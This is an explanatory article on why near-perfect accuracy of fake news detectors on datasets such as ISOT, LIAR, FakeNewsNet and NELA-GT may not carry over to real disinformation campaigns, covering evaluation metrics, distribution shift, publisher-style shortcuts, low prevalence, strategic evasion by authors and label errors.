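# Why Accuracy on Fake News Datasets May Not Carry Over to Detecting Real Disinformation Campaigns

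## Fake news datasets and how detectors are scored on them

Fake news detection is a branch of machine learning in which researchers build programs that sort news articles, posts or statements into true and false. Interest in it rose sharply after the 2016 United States presidential election, when fabricated stories spread widely on social media. Researchers usually gather many texts, label each one with a term such as "fake" or "real", train a program on most of them and count how often it labels the rest correctly. The program, called a *detector*, may be a classifier trained for the purpose or a large language model prompted for a verdict. Some detectors judge accounts instead of texts. A detector's *benchmark score* is its result on the held-back part of a fixed dataset.

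Many published benchmark scores are above 95%, and on one popular dataset they are often above 99%. The papers that report them tend to be motivated by larger problems. For example, Shehu, Teal and colleagues (2026), in *An explainable approach to fake news detection using PSO and mutual information*, introduce their detector with a warning that disinformation can manipulate elections and incite violence. A high score does not necessarily predict success against the organised efforts behind such harms. Xiao and Mayer (2023), in *SoK*, surveyed 248 well-cited papers on automated detection and concluded that the tasks researchers set are often quite different from the ones online services face.

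### Misinformation and disinformation campaigns

*Misinformation* is false or misleading content, whatever its author's intent. Someone who shares a bogus cure believing it works is spreading misinformation. A *disinformation campaign*, which many sources call an influence operation, is an organised effort to mislead an audience through deceptive content, sources or accounts. The organisers typically control a set of accounts, often alongside websites made to look like news outlets, and use them to repeat a few narratives over weeks or years. Some of what they publish may be true, or opinion that nobody can check, because the deception can be about who is speaking.

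Dataset builders disagree on how much intent matters. Shu, Mahudeswaran and colleagues (2018), in *FakeNewsNet*, define fake news as false information that people spread deliberately to deceive. Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets*, instead use the term "unreliable news" for all unverifiable and misleading content, malicious or not, because determining authors' intent was beyond the scope of their study. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2024), in *Yesterday's News*, surveyed the datasets in use and found that most definitions require an intent to deceive, but that the intent behind the items in several datasets is ambiguous. Satire and propaganda count as misinformation in some datasets and not in others.

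The label in a typical dataset records someone's judgement of a statement, an article or an outlet. None of the four datasets described below marks an item as part of a campaign.

### Three levels of labelling

Labeling news as true or false is expensive, and the main way to save money is to judge fewer, larger units. Verhoeven and colleagues distinguish three levels. At the claim level, experts check single statements. At the article level, they judge a whole document, which may contain many claims of varying accuracy. At the publisher level, they rate an outlet on its record, and every article from that outlet gets the same rating. Claim labels are the most precise, but they omit a statement's context and exclude claims that nobody can verify. Publisher labels are cheap enough to cover a million articles, but they introduce some *label noise*, meaning that some articles are labeled wrongly.

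LIAR is the standard example of claim labelling. Wang (2017), in *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire*, collected 12,836 short statements from PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site. The statements come from debates, television advertisements, interviews, tweets and Facebook posts, mostly between 2007 and 2016, and average about 18 words. A PolitiFact editor had rated each one on a six-step scale from "true" down to "pants on fire" and written a report giving the evidence. Wang reviewed a random sample of those reports to check the verdicts. Agreement was 0.82 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and reaches 1 when two judges always agree.

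Detectors have scored poorly on LIAR. Its six ratings are fairly evenly spread, so always guessing the most common one gives an accuracy of about 21%. Wang's best detector reached 27.0% from the text alone, and 27.4% with the speaker's party, job, home state and past ratings added. *Evaluation of Fake News Detection with Knowledge-Enhanced Language Models* (2022) lists a best result of 34.5% for the same six-way task without the speaker information.

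FakeNewsNet contains whole articles, which Shu and colleagues found by working backwards from fact-checks. Its political half again uses PolitiFact, whose verdicts give the web address of the page in question, so a program could fetch the text. If the page had disappeared, the program looked for a copy in the Wayback Machine, an internet archive, or took the closest match from a Google search. This produced 432 fake and 624 real articles.

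The celebrity half of FakeNewsNet uses GossipCop, a site that scored entertainment stories from 0 (fake) to 10 (real). The team counted every story scored below 5 as fake. That covered nearly 90% of GossipCop's stories and left very little real news, so the team also crawled the entertainment site E! Online and counted all of its articles as real. GossipCop didn't link to the stories it debunked, and its headlines stated the correction ("Jennifer Aniston NOT Wearing…"). To look for the original stories, the team's program removed the negative words from these headlines and searched for the rest. The result was 5,323 fake articles and 16,817 real ones. As Verhoeven and colleagues point out, FakeNewsNet therefore mixes labels assigned at different levels. The political half applies a verdict on one claim to the whole article, while the celebrity half labels fake articles individually and real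 ones by publisher.

The NELA-GT datasets label news outlets rather than individual articles. *NELA-GT-2018* (Nørregaard, Horne and Adalı, 2019), the first edition, contains 713,000 articles gathered from 194 outlets over ten months of 2018, along with ratings of those outlets from eight assessment sites. *NELA-GT-2022* (Gruppi, Horne and Adali, 2022) is larger, with 1,778,361 articles from 361 outlets, collected by software that read each outlet's news feed twice a day for a year. Its labels come from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates outlets for factual reporting, and cover 337 of the outlets. The team also grouped these ratings into reliable, mixed and unreliable. Gruppi and colleagues urge anyone testing a detector to compare ratings from more than one source.

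ISOT, from the University of Victoria in Canada, takes the same idea to an extreme. All 21,417 of its real articles come from the news agency Reuters, and its 23,481 fake articles come from websites that PolitiFact and Wikipedia had flagged as unreliable. Most of the texts date from 2016 and 2017 and deal with politics or world news. ISOT is convenient and very popular because it is large and free and has only two labels. But its real and fake articles have no publisher in common. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) observes that they therefore differ in house style as well as in truthfulness.

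### Training, validation and test data

A detector can do well on texts it has already seen by memorising them, so researchers split a dataset into three parts. The detector learns from the training set. The researchers use the validation set to choose between versions of the detector, for instance to decide how long to train it. They use the test set for neither step, and report the detector's score on it in the paper. Siwek, Stankowski and Stodolski (2026), in *Trust Oriented Explainable AI for Fake News Detection*, split ISOT into 63% training, 7% validation and 30% test data, and used the test data only for the final assessment. Verma used 70%, 10% and 20%.

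Both studies divided their articles at random. A *random split* like this ignores who published an article, what it is about and when it appeared. Verma's split also kept the share of fake articles the same in all three parts, a common refinement. Shehu and colleagues used another variant, cross-validation. They divided the data into five parts, used each part once as the test set, and averaged the five results. This makes the score less dependent on a single split, but the articles are still assigned at random.

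If the dataset contains no duplicates, a random split keeps the test articles out of the training set, but closely related articles can still end up there. If Reuters filed ten reports on one summit, a 70/10/20 split would on average put seven in the training set and two in the test set. The score then measures how well a detector handles unseen articles from outlets, stories and months that also appear in its training data.

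### Reading the scores

One set of results is enough to define the usual measures. Verma trained a simple linear classifier, which adds up weights for the words and word pairs in an article, on a cleaned copy of ISOT. On the 7,766 test articles it gave these counts:

| | Detector's verdict: fake | Detector's verdict: real |
|---|---|---|
| **Dataset label: fake** | 3,536 true positives (TP) | 44 false negatives (FN) |
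| **Dataset label: real** | 24 false positives (FP) | 4,162 true negatives (TN) |

"Positive" here means fake, so a false positive is a legitimate article that a platform acting on the verdict would suppress, and a false negative is a fake article that it would let through. Not every study follows this convention. Siwek and colleagues coded true articles as 1 and false ones as 0, and swapping the classes changes what precision and recall measure.

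| Measure | Meaning | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | share of all verdicts that match the label | 7,698 / 7,766 = 99.1% |
| Precision | of the articles called fake, the share with a fake label | 3,536 / 3,560 = 99.3% |
| Recall | of the articles with a fake label, the share the detector caught | 3,536 / 3,580 = 98.8% |
| False-positive rate | of the articles with a real label, the share called fake | 24 / 4,186 = 0.57% |
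| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR / (P + R) | 0.990 |

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a detector cannot earn a high F1 by being precise and missing nearly everything. F1 has a blind spot of its own, though, because true negatives do not enter into it. Suppose a program called every one of the 7,766 articles fake. Its recall would be 100% and its precision 46.1%, and its F1 would come out at a respectable-looking 0.63 for no work at all. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) guards against this by using all four cells:

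$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

It runs from −1, when every verdict is wrong, to 1, when every verdict is right, and is near 0 when the verdicts have no relation to the labels. Verma's detector scores 0.982. For the program that calls everything fake, the formula gives zero divided by zero, which by convention counts as 0.

All of these measures depend on a threshold. Most detectors give each article a score for how fake it looks and label it fake if the score is above the threshold. Two other measures use no threshold and depend only on how well the scores rank fake articles above real ones. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen fake article scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Average precision is calculated by going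 down the ranking from the highest score, recording at each fake article the share of articles so far that are fake, and averaging those shares.

Suppose a detector ranks five articles from most to least suspicious, and their true labels are fake, fake, real, fake, real. There are six ways to pair a fake article with a real one, and the fake one ranks higher in five of them, so AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Average precision uses the share of fakes among the articles ranked down to and including each fake. These shares are 1, 1 and 3/4, so average precision is 0.92. Verma's detector scored 0.9995 on both measures.

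### Near-perfect scores on a hard task

Very high accuracy is routine on these datasets. *Enhancing fake news detection with transformer-based deep learning* (Raza, Abdulkadir and colleagues, 2025) reports 95.3% accuracy on WELFake, a collection of 72,134 articles, using only the text. Shehu and colleagues report 99.99% on ISOT. In the same comparison, BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, three pretrained language models from 2018 and 2019, all scored above 99%, and plain logistic regression, a much older method, scored 98.8%.

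This is puzzling because checking a statement normally takes evidence from outside it. One item in LIAR is Nancy Pelosi's assertion on *Meet the Press* that everybody would get lower rates under the health care law. PolitiFact rated it false because the study her staff cited suggested that some people would pay more. The wording of her statement doesn't reveal this. A detector that is given only the text and can't look anything up should do poorly on such cases, and on LIAR it does. Shehu and colleagues cite a combination of three language models that scored 99.94% on ISOT and 67.88% on LIAR. The LIAR figure is higher than usual, presumably because the six ratings were merged into two.

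That contrast is weak evidence by itself, because a LIAR statement is a sentence or so long and an ISOT article has around 400 words. A detector has far more to go on in ISOT, and some of it might bear on truth. Verma writes that either the task is easier than it looks or the scores measure something other than the ability to judge truth. One result from Shehu and colleagues favours the second explanation. Their method finds the smallest set of features that still separates fake from real, and on ISOT it needed two on average. A typical pair was the length of an article's title and the subject heading under which the dataset files it.

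## The statistical argument for expecting a gap

Title length and subject heading are enough to separate fake articles from real ones in the ISOT dataset, but nobody would trust them to catch a disinformation campaign. The reasons for that distrust apply equally to detectors whose workings are harder to inspect.

### Two error rates

Let *d* be a document, *y* its correct label (1 for fake, 0 for real) and *f*(*d*) the detector's verdict. Verma distinguishes the error rate on documents drawn from the dataset's distribution from the error rate on documents drawn from the stream where someone uses the detector:

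$$R_{\text{bench}}(f) = \Pr_{(d,y)\sim P_{\text{bench}}}[f(d)\neq y], \qquad R_{\text{dep}}(f) = \Pr_{(d,y)\sim P_{\text{dep}}}[f(d)\neq y]$$

A test score estimates the benchmark error well when the split is random and the test set has a few thousand items. Verma resampled the ISOT test set 2,000 times and obtained a 95% interval for accuracy of 98.9% to 99.3%. That interval reflects only random variation in which ISOT articles landed in the test set, so it would be just as narrow if the detector failed on everything outside ISOT.

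Treating the score as an estimate of deployment error assumes that the dataset and the deployment data have the same distribution, or nearly the same. Testing within the dataset can't check that assumption, however large the test set is.

### How the distributions can differ

Probability theory allows two ways of factoring the joint distribution of documents and labels:

$$P(d,y) = P(d)\,P(y\mid d) = P(y)\,P(d\mid y)$$

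A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data a detector was trained on and the data it is used on. Statisticians classify such shifts by which of these factors changes.

In *covariate shift*, the distribution of documents, P(*d*), changes, but any given document would still get the same label. For example, a detector trained on articles about the 2016 election may later have to classify short posts about vaccines, and the rules it learned may or may not work on them.

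*Prior shift* is a change in *prevalence*, the share P(*y* = 1) of items that really are fake. Fake items and real items each look as they did before. Fake articles make up 46% of Verma's cleaned copy of ISOT, far more than in most live streams.

*Concept shift* is a change in P(*y* | *d*), so that the same document should now get a different label. This can happen because the world has changed, as when "the minister has resigned" is false on Monday and true on Tuesday. It can also happen because the labels now answer a different question. ISOT's labels record what kind of outlet published an article, whereas a platform looking for a disinformation campaign wants to know who is behind an account. If a fake account reposts an accurate Reuters story, the correct label is "real" for ISOT and "part of a campaign" for the platform.

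A new campaign can easily bring all three at once.

### Why the data cannot separate style from truth

Verma's explanation of how a detector can go wrong without losing any marks starts by writing each document as a pair, *d* = (*s*, *c*). Here *s* is the style, formatting and editorial habit that come from the publisher, and *c* is the content that bears on whether the document is true. Suppose that every publisher in a dataset has only one label, as in ISOT, and suppose for the moment that all the labels are correct. The dataset then fills only two of four possible cells:

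| | Content is true | Content is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Style of Reuters** | labelled real | no examples |
| **Style of a flagged website** | no examples | labelled fake |

Suppose one rule calls an article fake if its style is that of a flagged website, and another calls it fake if its content is false. Both rules correctly classify every article in the training and test sets. They disagree only about false articles that lack a flagged site's style and true articles that have it, and the dataset contains neither. Since both rules fit the data perfectly, the data can't determine which is correct. Statisticians call this a failure of *identifiability*. Another 100,000 articles from the same outlets wouldn't supply the missing kinds of article, and a bigger model wouldn't help either. According to Verma, only changing the data or the test protocol removes the bias.

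Training could in principle still arrive at the content rule, but minimising error favours whichever features are easiest to extract. Word counts reveal house style, while judging the content usually requires outside evidence. Style is then a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the label in the dataset but has no reliable link to truth.

The style rule's deployment error is the share of live items that fall into the two cells left empty in the benchmark. Suppose 3% of live items are false claims in sober agency prose and 5% are true stories from sites that look like the flagged ones. The style rule then misclassifies 8% of items, while the content rule misclassifies none. If a campaign imitates agency style in everything it publishes, the style rule misses all of it. A classifier with a perfect benchmark score can therefore have any deployment error from 0 to 100%.

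When a dataset labels articles by publisher, a program that only recognises outlets can outscore a perfect fact-checker, not just match it. Suppose 10% of a flagged outlet's articles are accurate. The dataset still labels them fake, so the fact-checker would score 90% on that outlet and the program that recognised the outlet would score 100%.

The argument depends on the publisher predicting the label, so a dataset could avoid the problem by including true and false articles from the same outlets, in the same style. A rule based on style would then get some of them wrong. LIAR is closer to this, since it can include both true and false statements by the same politician.

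### Precision when fakes are rare

Prior shift deserves separate treatment because its effect on precision can be calculated exactly. Let π be the prevalence, *r* the recall and φ the false-positive rate. Out of *N* items, π*N* are fake and the detector catches *r*π*N* of them. The other (1 − π)*N* are real, and it wrongly flags φ(1 − π)*N* of those. In the ratio of correct flags to all flags, *N* cancels:

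$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + \varphi(1-\pi)}$$

Take a detector with 99% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, and run it on 100,000 items:

| Prevalence | Fake items | Fakes caught | Real items flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50,000 | 49,500 | 500 | 99% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 990 | 990 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 99 | 999 | 9% |

The detector is the same in every row, with 99% accuracy. As real items become more common, the 1% of them that it wrongly flags first match and then far outnumber the fakes. At 0.1% prevalence, a program that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate. Verma's detector has a lower false-positive rate and does somewhat better, but its precision would still fall from 99.3% on ISOT to 63.5% at 1% prevalence and 14.7% at 0.1%.

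By the same formula, a detector with 99% recall can wrongly flag at most about one in 9,000 real items if it is to reach 90% precision at 0.1% prevalence. Verma's test set has 4,186 real articles. If a detector flagged none of them, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that its false-positive rate is below about one in 1,400. Test sets of this size are therefore too small to show that a detector is precise enough when fakes are rare, even if their articles resemble those in the live stream.

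Whether 9% precision is acceptable depends on how the platform uses the flags. If it deletes everything the detector flags, it removes about ten legitimate items for each fake. If people review the flagged items first, they read 1,098 items instead of 100,000 and find 99 of the 100 fakes.

### How common fake news is

Published estimates range from a few thousandths of one per cent to about 25%, mostly because researchers counted different things and divided by different totals.

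The lowest estimates for fake news in general come from measuring it as a share of everything people watch and read. *Evaluating the fake news problem at the scale of the information ecosystem* (Allen, Howland and colleagues, 2020) combined panels that tracked Americans' television, desktop and mobile use from 2016 to 2018. Americans spent about 460 minutes a day on media, and fake news took up 0.15% of that time, or roughly 40 seconds. It made up about 1% of the time spent on news. The study counted time on any of 98 listed websites as fake news. The list included hyperpartisan sites such as Breitbart, which raises the estimate, but the method missed false stories from generally reliable outlets and social media posts that linked to no website.

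Other studies that used lists of websites calculated fake news as a share of a narrower total. *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), a French study of how people talk about fake news, tabulates several of them. Fake news sites accounted for 1.18% of the political information that 16,442 American Twitter users were exposed to in late 2016, and for 5.9% of the news that a panel of 2,525 Americans consumed in their web browsers that autumn. In France in 2020, the share was 0.16% of all time online but 5% of the time people spent on online news. The two French figures cover the same people and websites, but the second is about thirty times the first because its denominator is much smaller.

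*The science of fake news* (2023) recommends counting by publisher on the grounds that the publisher's intent and process define fake news, and because researchers then don't have to judge every story. This is reasonable for estimating exposure, but it assumes, as publisher-level labels do, that a story's publisher indicates whether the story is true. These estimates therefore can't show how often unreliable publishers run true stories or reliable ones run false stories.

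Judging individual posts gives much higher numbers, at least on contentious subjects. For Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026), professional fact-checkers examined posts from October 2025 on six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. They took 500 posts per platform and country, with widely viewed posts more likely to be selected. About 25% of the TikTok sample was false or misleading, compared with 15% on Facebook, 11% on X and 1% on LinkedIn. These shares don't represent the platforms as a whole, because the team collected posts by searching for keywords on five risky topics, such as health and migration, and half of the keywords were ambiguous or typical of misinformation. The figures also combine honest mistakes with deliberate deception because, as the report explains, nobody can establish intent from an isolated post.

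These figures do not measure the prevalence of a disinformation campaign. One of the few direct measurements concerns the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran fake American accounts around the 2016 election. Stretch (2017), in *Testimony of Colin Stretch*, told the United States Senate on Facebook's behalf that content from the agency's pages made up about one in 23,000 items in users' news feeds over two years. At that prevalence, the detector with 99% recall and a 1% false positive rate would raise about 230 false alarms for each post it caught. The one-in-23,000 figure covers only the pages that Facebook had found, so it is a lower bound on what the agency published.

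Posts from the same organisation were much less rare when compared only with posts from news media and politicians. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) examined the timelines of 1,496 American Twitter users. In the last month of the 2016 campaign, these contained on average about 4 posts a day from the Russian accounts, 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians, which puts the Russian share at just under 3%. That average is not typical of the users, since 1% of them had 70% of the exposures and the median user had none.

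Web search has a similar split. According to *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search*, people ended up on unreliable sites in 0.3% to 0.4% of ordinary searches, but in about 90% of searches for such a site.

So there is no single prevalence to put into the formula. Someone who runs a detector on every post on a platform should expect a prevalence well below 1% for any one campaign, and correspondingly low precision. Someone who runs it only on posts that users have reported, or on accounts that an investigator already suspects, may face a prevalence closer to that of a research dataset. Most of the estimates above also measure time or views, while the formula needs a share of items. Converting them would require knowing how much attention a typical fake item gets.

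### Authors who adapt

The live stream considered so far differs from the dataset but does not change in response to the detector. However, a campaign's writers can change what they write because of the detector. *Strategic classification* is the branch of machine learning theory that studies this behavior.

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, model it as a game. A player called Jury publishes a classifier *f*, which accepts an input (+1) or rejects it (−1). A player called Contestant starts with an input *x* and may change it to *y* at a cost *c*(*x*, *y*). Contestant chooses the change that pays best:

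$$\Delta(x) = \arg\max_y \; f(y) - c(x,y)$$

Acceptance is worth 2 more to Contestant than rejection, so Contestant changes a rejected input whenever some version that *f* accepts costs less than 2. Jury's payoff is the probability that *f*(Δ(*x*)) matches the true label of the original *x*. A benchmark score measures how often *f*(*x*) matches that label, which is Jury's payoff in the special case where Contestant changes no inputs.

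How much a detector loses therefore depends on these costs. Hardt and colleagues use the example of a spammer whose message links to malware. Removing the link would get the message through but would also defeat its purpose. The corresponding distinction for fake news is between *s* and *c*. Suppose, purely for illustration, that rewording a story in agency style costs its author 0.1 and dropping the false claim costs 5. If the detector relies on style, the author rewords the story and gets through. If it relies on content, the author would have to drop the false claim, which costs more than getting through is worth. The shortcut that training finds most easily is also the easiest for an author to remove. Xiao and Mayer similarly complained that methods in the literature often target proxies that are easy to evade. Facebook seems to have reasoned the same way. Stretch told the Senate that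 its systems focused on behaviour that is "very difficult for bad actors to fake", such as an account's connections to other accounts.

Jury can anticipate all this. Hardt and colleagues prove that an efficient algorithm can find a classifier close to the best possible one when the cost function has a fairly simple form, in which each version of an input has its own value and the cost of a change is the value lost. For cost functions in general, even getting close to the best classifier is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method exists unless the conjecture that P ≠ NP is false. They also tested their approach on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, where it beat a standard classifier even when they assumed only a little gaming.

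Even the best possible classifier may perform poorly. If every change costs less than 2, any classifier that accepts something ends up accepting everything, and Jury can do no better than guess the more common class. Hardening a classifier also burdens the people it classifies. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues prove that any gain to the institution from a more conservative boundary increases this burden. Here, it would fall partly on honest small publishers whose websites resemble the flagged ones. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2020) distinguishes gaming from improvement, which changes the quality the classifier is meant to measure. For example, replacing a false story with a true one would be improvement, while rewording it is gaming.

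How far the model fits real campaigns is uncertain. In the model, Contestant knows everything about the classifier and has perfect judgement. Real operators may not know which detector a platform uses, although Hardt and colleagues warn that secrecy is fragile because outsiders can learn a lot by watching what gets through. Later work loosens other assumptions. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) considers a learner who doesn't know how much effort it takes the other side to adapt and has to publish one classifier after another. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) replaces the perfectly rational agents with behaviourally realistic ones. An operator who is lazy or has never been blocked may not adapt at all. Experiments in which researchers rewrite the texts can test whether low-effort changes succeed, but not whether campaigns bother to make them.

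### Whether text alone can reveal falsehood

This would matter less if false texts had a distinguishing feature that no publisher or author could remove, but researchers disagree about whether they do.

Søe (2018), in *Algorithmic detection of misinformation and disinformation*, draws on the philosophy of language to argue that detectors are designed to look for the wrong thing. She starts from Paul Grice's distinction between what a sentence literally means and what a speaker means by it. In Grice's example, a teacher writes a reference for Mr X, who has applied for a job in philosophy. The teacher writes only that Mr X's English is excellent and that he attended tutorials regularly. Any reader will infer that Mr X is no good at philosophy. If he is good at it and the teacher wants to hide this, the letter is disinformation even though every sentence in it is true. Irony is the reverse case,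 since it is literally false but not misleading.

Søe therefore defines disinformation as intentionally misleading content and misinformation as unintentionally misleading content. Either can be true or false. A detector that looks for false statements would pass the letter about Mr X and flag the irony. Søe also suggests that automatic detection is impossible, because algorithms process language literally and cannot infer what a speaker implies.

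On the other side, Xiao and Mayer describe research that finds "fingerprints" in misleading texts, such as emotional language and a smaller range of words. They don't settle the dispute, but they know of no robust feature that identifies misinformation from the meaning of a statement alone.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a fingerprint is a statistical tendency and can be real even if some misleading texts lack it. Søe's example shows that the same text can deserve different labels in different circumstances. If the letter about Mr X is honest in 70% of the cases where someone writes it and deceptive in 30%, a detector given only the letter must be wrong at least 30% of the time. Such texts therefore have a minimum error rate, but the example doesn't show how common they are.

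The last step of Søe's argument is also dated, because it rests on writings from 1992 and 2008, and current language models can often work out an implication like the one about Mr X. They can't tell from the letter whether he is good at philosophy, but a detector could in principle look up outside evidence of that. Intent is harder to look up, though not everyone agrees that it is essential to disinformation. Simion (2023), in *Knowledge and Disinformation*, argues that disinformation doesn't have to be false or intended to mislead, and defines it by the ignorance it generates.

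The claim that fingerprints are indelible is much stronger than the claim that they exist, and both of the earlier problems apply to it. If researchers find emotional language in articles from flagged websites and not in articles from Reuters, they may have found only a difference between publishers. Writers can also easily tone down the emotion. A useful fingerprint would have to distinguish a publisher's false articles from its true ones, and remain even when the author tries to remove it.

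### What a new threshold can repair

Theory shows that a gap between benchmark and deployment accuracy is possible and gives reasons to expect one, but it doesn't give the size. The size depends on how many live items fall into the cells that the dataset left empty, how far authors adapt, and how often context changes the meaning of a text. Each of these has to be measured.

Part of the gap is also repairable. If only the prevalence has changed, the detector still ranks items as well as it did before, and its operator can correct the scores. Suppose the scores are accurate probabilities for the training data. The odds that an item is fake then need multiplying by the ratio of the new prior odds to the old:

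$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = \frac{p_{\text{old}}}{1-p_{\text{old}}} \times \frac{\pi_{\text{dep}}/(1-\pi_{\text{dep}})}{\pi_{\text{bench}}/(1-\pi_{\text{bench}})}$$

If fakes make up 50% of the training data but only 1% of the items the detector sees in use, a score of 0.99 corresponds to a one-half probability that an item is fake. An operator who wants to flag only items that are more likely fake than real should therefore raise the threshold from 0.5 to 0.99. This raises precision, but the detector misses more fakes.

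Correcting for prevalence can't improve the detector's ranking of items, so it doesn't help if the detector has learned publishers' styles. In Verma's tests on ISOT, the correction recovered most, but not all, of a large fall in F1. It also requires some knowledge of the new stream, and Verma notes that a real deployment wouldn't have the labelled data for this. Labels are laborious to collect when fakes are rare. At a prevalence of 0.1%, someone would have to check about 100,000 randomly chosen items to find 100 fakes.

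## Audits of labels and of how the articles were chosen

The argument about style and truth rested on the simplifying assumption that every label in a dataset is correct. Several teams have tested that assumption by rereading the articles. Others have examined how the articles were chosen, because a careless choice can reveal the labels.

### Labels inherited from the publisher

Zhou and colleagues illustrate label noise with a *Daily Mail* story from September 2018, which reported that Roy Moore, a former Senate candidate in Alabama, was suing the comedian Sacha Baron Cohen for $95 million. The story was accurate, and the BBC published much the same story that day. But Media Bias/Fact Check gives the *Daily Mail* a low rating for factual reporting, so a dataset that labels articles by publisher counts the story as unreliable.

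To get an error rate rather than a single example, Park, Mergerson and colleagues (2023), in *Misinformation Detection Algorithms and Fairness across Political Ideologies*, took 1,000 articles from NELA-GT-2018. Half came from publishers that the rating company NewsGuard considered credible and half from publishers that it did not. Two doctoral students in journalism, one of them a former professional fact-checker, compared each article's claims with fact-checks, official documents and reports in reputable newspapers. They excluded articles that were not about American politics, leaned neither left nor right, or were impossible to verify. Of the 706 that remained, they judged 516 mostly true, 169 a mix of true and false, and 21 mostly false. The study counted both the mixed and the mostly false articles as fake.

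| | Article judged fake | Article judged real |
|---|---|---|
| **Publisher rated fake** | 118 | 250 |
| **Publisher rated real** | 72 | 222 |

The publisher's rating matched the judgement of the article in 340 of these 662 cases (51%), about what a coin toss would achieve. *Bipartisan Report*, a left-leaning site, was rated fake, but only 12 of its 76 articles were judged fake. *NewsBusters*, a right-leaning site, was rated real, but 32 of its 79 articles were judged fake. The ratings were slightly informative, since 32% of the articles from publishers rated fake were judged fake, compared with 24% of those from other publishers.

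The 51% is not an error rate for NELA as a whole, because leaving out neutral articles probably removed many accurate reports by credible outlets. The table also omits 44 articles by CNN and NPR, all of which the students judged mostly true. Adding them back raises the agreement to 54%. If half-truths counted as real, leaving only the 21 mostly false articles as fake, agreement would fall to between 41% and 48%, because nearly all the articles from publishers rated fake would then count as real.

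In a smaller check, Verhoeven and colleagues read 157 NELA articles from several years, spread across types of publisher and political leanings, and asked whether each one broke common journalistic norms. Thirty did, 26 of them from publishers rated unreliable. A good rating was therefore a fairly safe guide to an article in this sample. A bad rating was not, because even if the unreliable publishers supplied only a third of the sample, about half of their articles passed. The test was also easier to pass than a fact-check, since a false story can follow every norm of journalistic writing.

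### Articles with somebody else's label

Errors also arise when software collects the articles. FakeNewsNet's builders had to search Google for a reworded headline to guess which story each GossipCop verdict referred to. Zhou and colleagues found a few cases in which the retrieved article could not support its label. One article labelled unreliable, "NYC terror attack: Celebrities react on social media", reproduces the condolences that celebrities tweeted after a truck driver killed eight people in Manhattan. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the search returned the wrong page. They didn't measure how common such cases are.

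NELA doesn't match articles to fact-checks, but its software sometimes credited articles to the wrong publisher. Verhoeven and colleagues found so many labelling errors in the 2017–2022 editions that they relabelled everything. They removed about 237,000 articles from six news aggregators, which mostly republish other outlets' work. In total, they discarded about 43% of the 7.2 million articles, including duplicates, prayers, podcast blurbs and web server messages such as "403 Forbidden". Before this cleaning, an error page from an unreliable site counted as an unreliable news article. At least two sites changed owners while the software was collecting from them, so one rating covered two different publishers.

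### Lists and definitions that disagree

Even with perfect record-keeping, researchers would still have to decide which publishers to call fake. In *Higher Ground?*, Bozarth, Saraf and Budak (2020) measured how much this choice changes the estimated share of fake news. They collected about a million tweets from December 2015 to the end of 2016 that mentioned Hillary Clinton or Donald Trump and linked to a news site. They calculated the share of fake news using each of five published lists of fake news sites, combined with each of three lists of traditional outlets. For the same tweets, the share ranged from 2% to 40% depending on the lists used.

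Most of that difference came from sites whose factual record the list makers called mixed. Without them, the range shrank to 1.3% to 20.1%. Each of these sites received an average of 700 to 2,400 tweets, depending on the list, while a traditional outlet received 150 to 660.

The five lists named 1,884 sites altogether, but only 5.7% of the sites were on all five and about half were on just one. Some of this mismatch comes from differences in coverage rather than disagreement about particular sites. The list by the Daily Dot, a news site, has 175 entries and the one by Media Bias/Fact Check has 1,183. Even if the longer list contained every site on the shorter one, they would share only 15% of their combined sites, and they actually share 8%. A site's absence from a list usually doesn't mean that anybody has judged it reliable. Bozarth and colleagues found that list makers add popular sites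 first and obscure ones later, and rarely remove any.

Raters agree much more about outlets they have all judged. *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of expert ratings and found that they generally correlated highly. Experts therefore tend to rank outlets similarly, but they differ more about which outlets to examine and how bad an outlet must be to count as fake.

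Satire raises a different problem, because the same text can be a joke on one site and a deception on another. The 2016 story that Pope Francis had endorsed Donald Trump began as satire, and a hyperpartisan site later ran it as news. FakeNewsCorpus, a set of about 700 articles from questionable publishers, excludes satire, while Verhoeven and colleagues count satirical sites as unreliable in their benchmark, misinfo-general. A detector that correctly applies what it learned from one dataset may therefore be marked wrong on the other.

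Half-truths cause the same problem on a larger scale. As Xiao and Mayer point out, PolitiFact's ratings include "half true", but FEVER, a widely used dataset of claims, has only "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information". Anyone who reduces either set of labels to true and false has to decide how to treat the middle ones. In Park and colleagues' study, that decision determined the label of 169 of the 190 fake articles.

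### What fact-checkers leave out

Datasets built from fact-checks avoid the publisher problem, but their contents depend on what fact-checkers choose to examine. Fact-checkers prefer stories that many people have seen and that evidence can settle, and Verhoeven and colleagues warn that the resulting datasets over-represent popular and unambiguous falsehoods. Users also influence the choice, because most platforms rely on their reports to decide which stories to check first. Gummadi and co-authors surveyed 15,000 people and found systematic errors in how people judged the truth of news stories.

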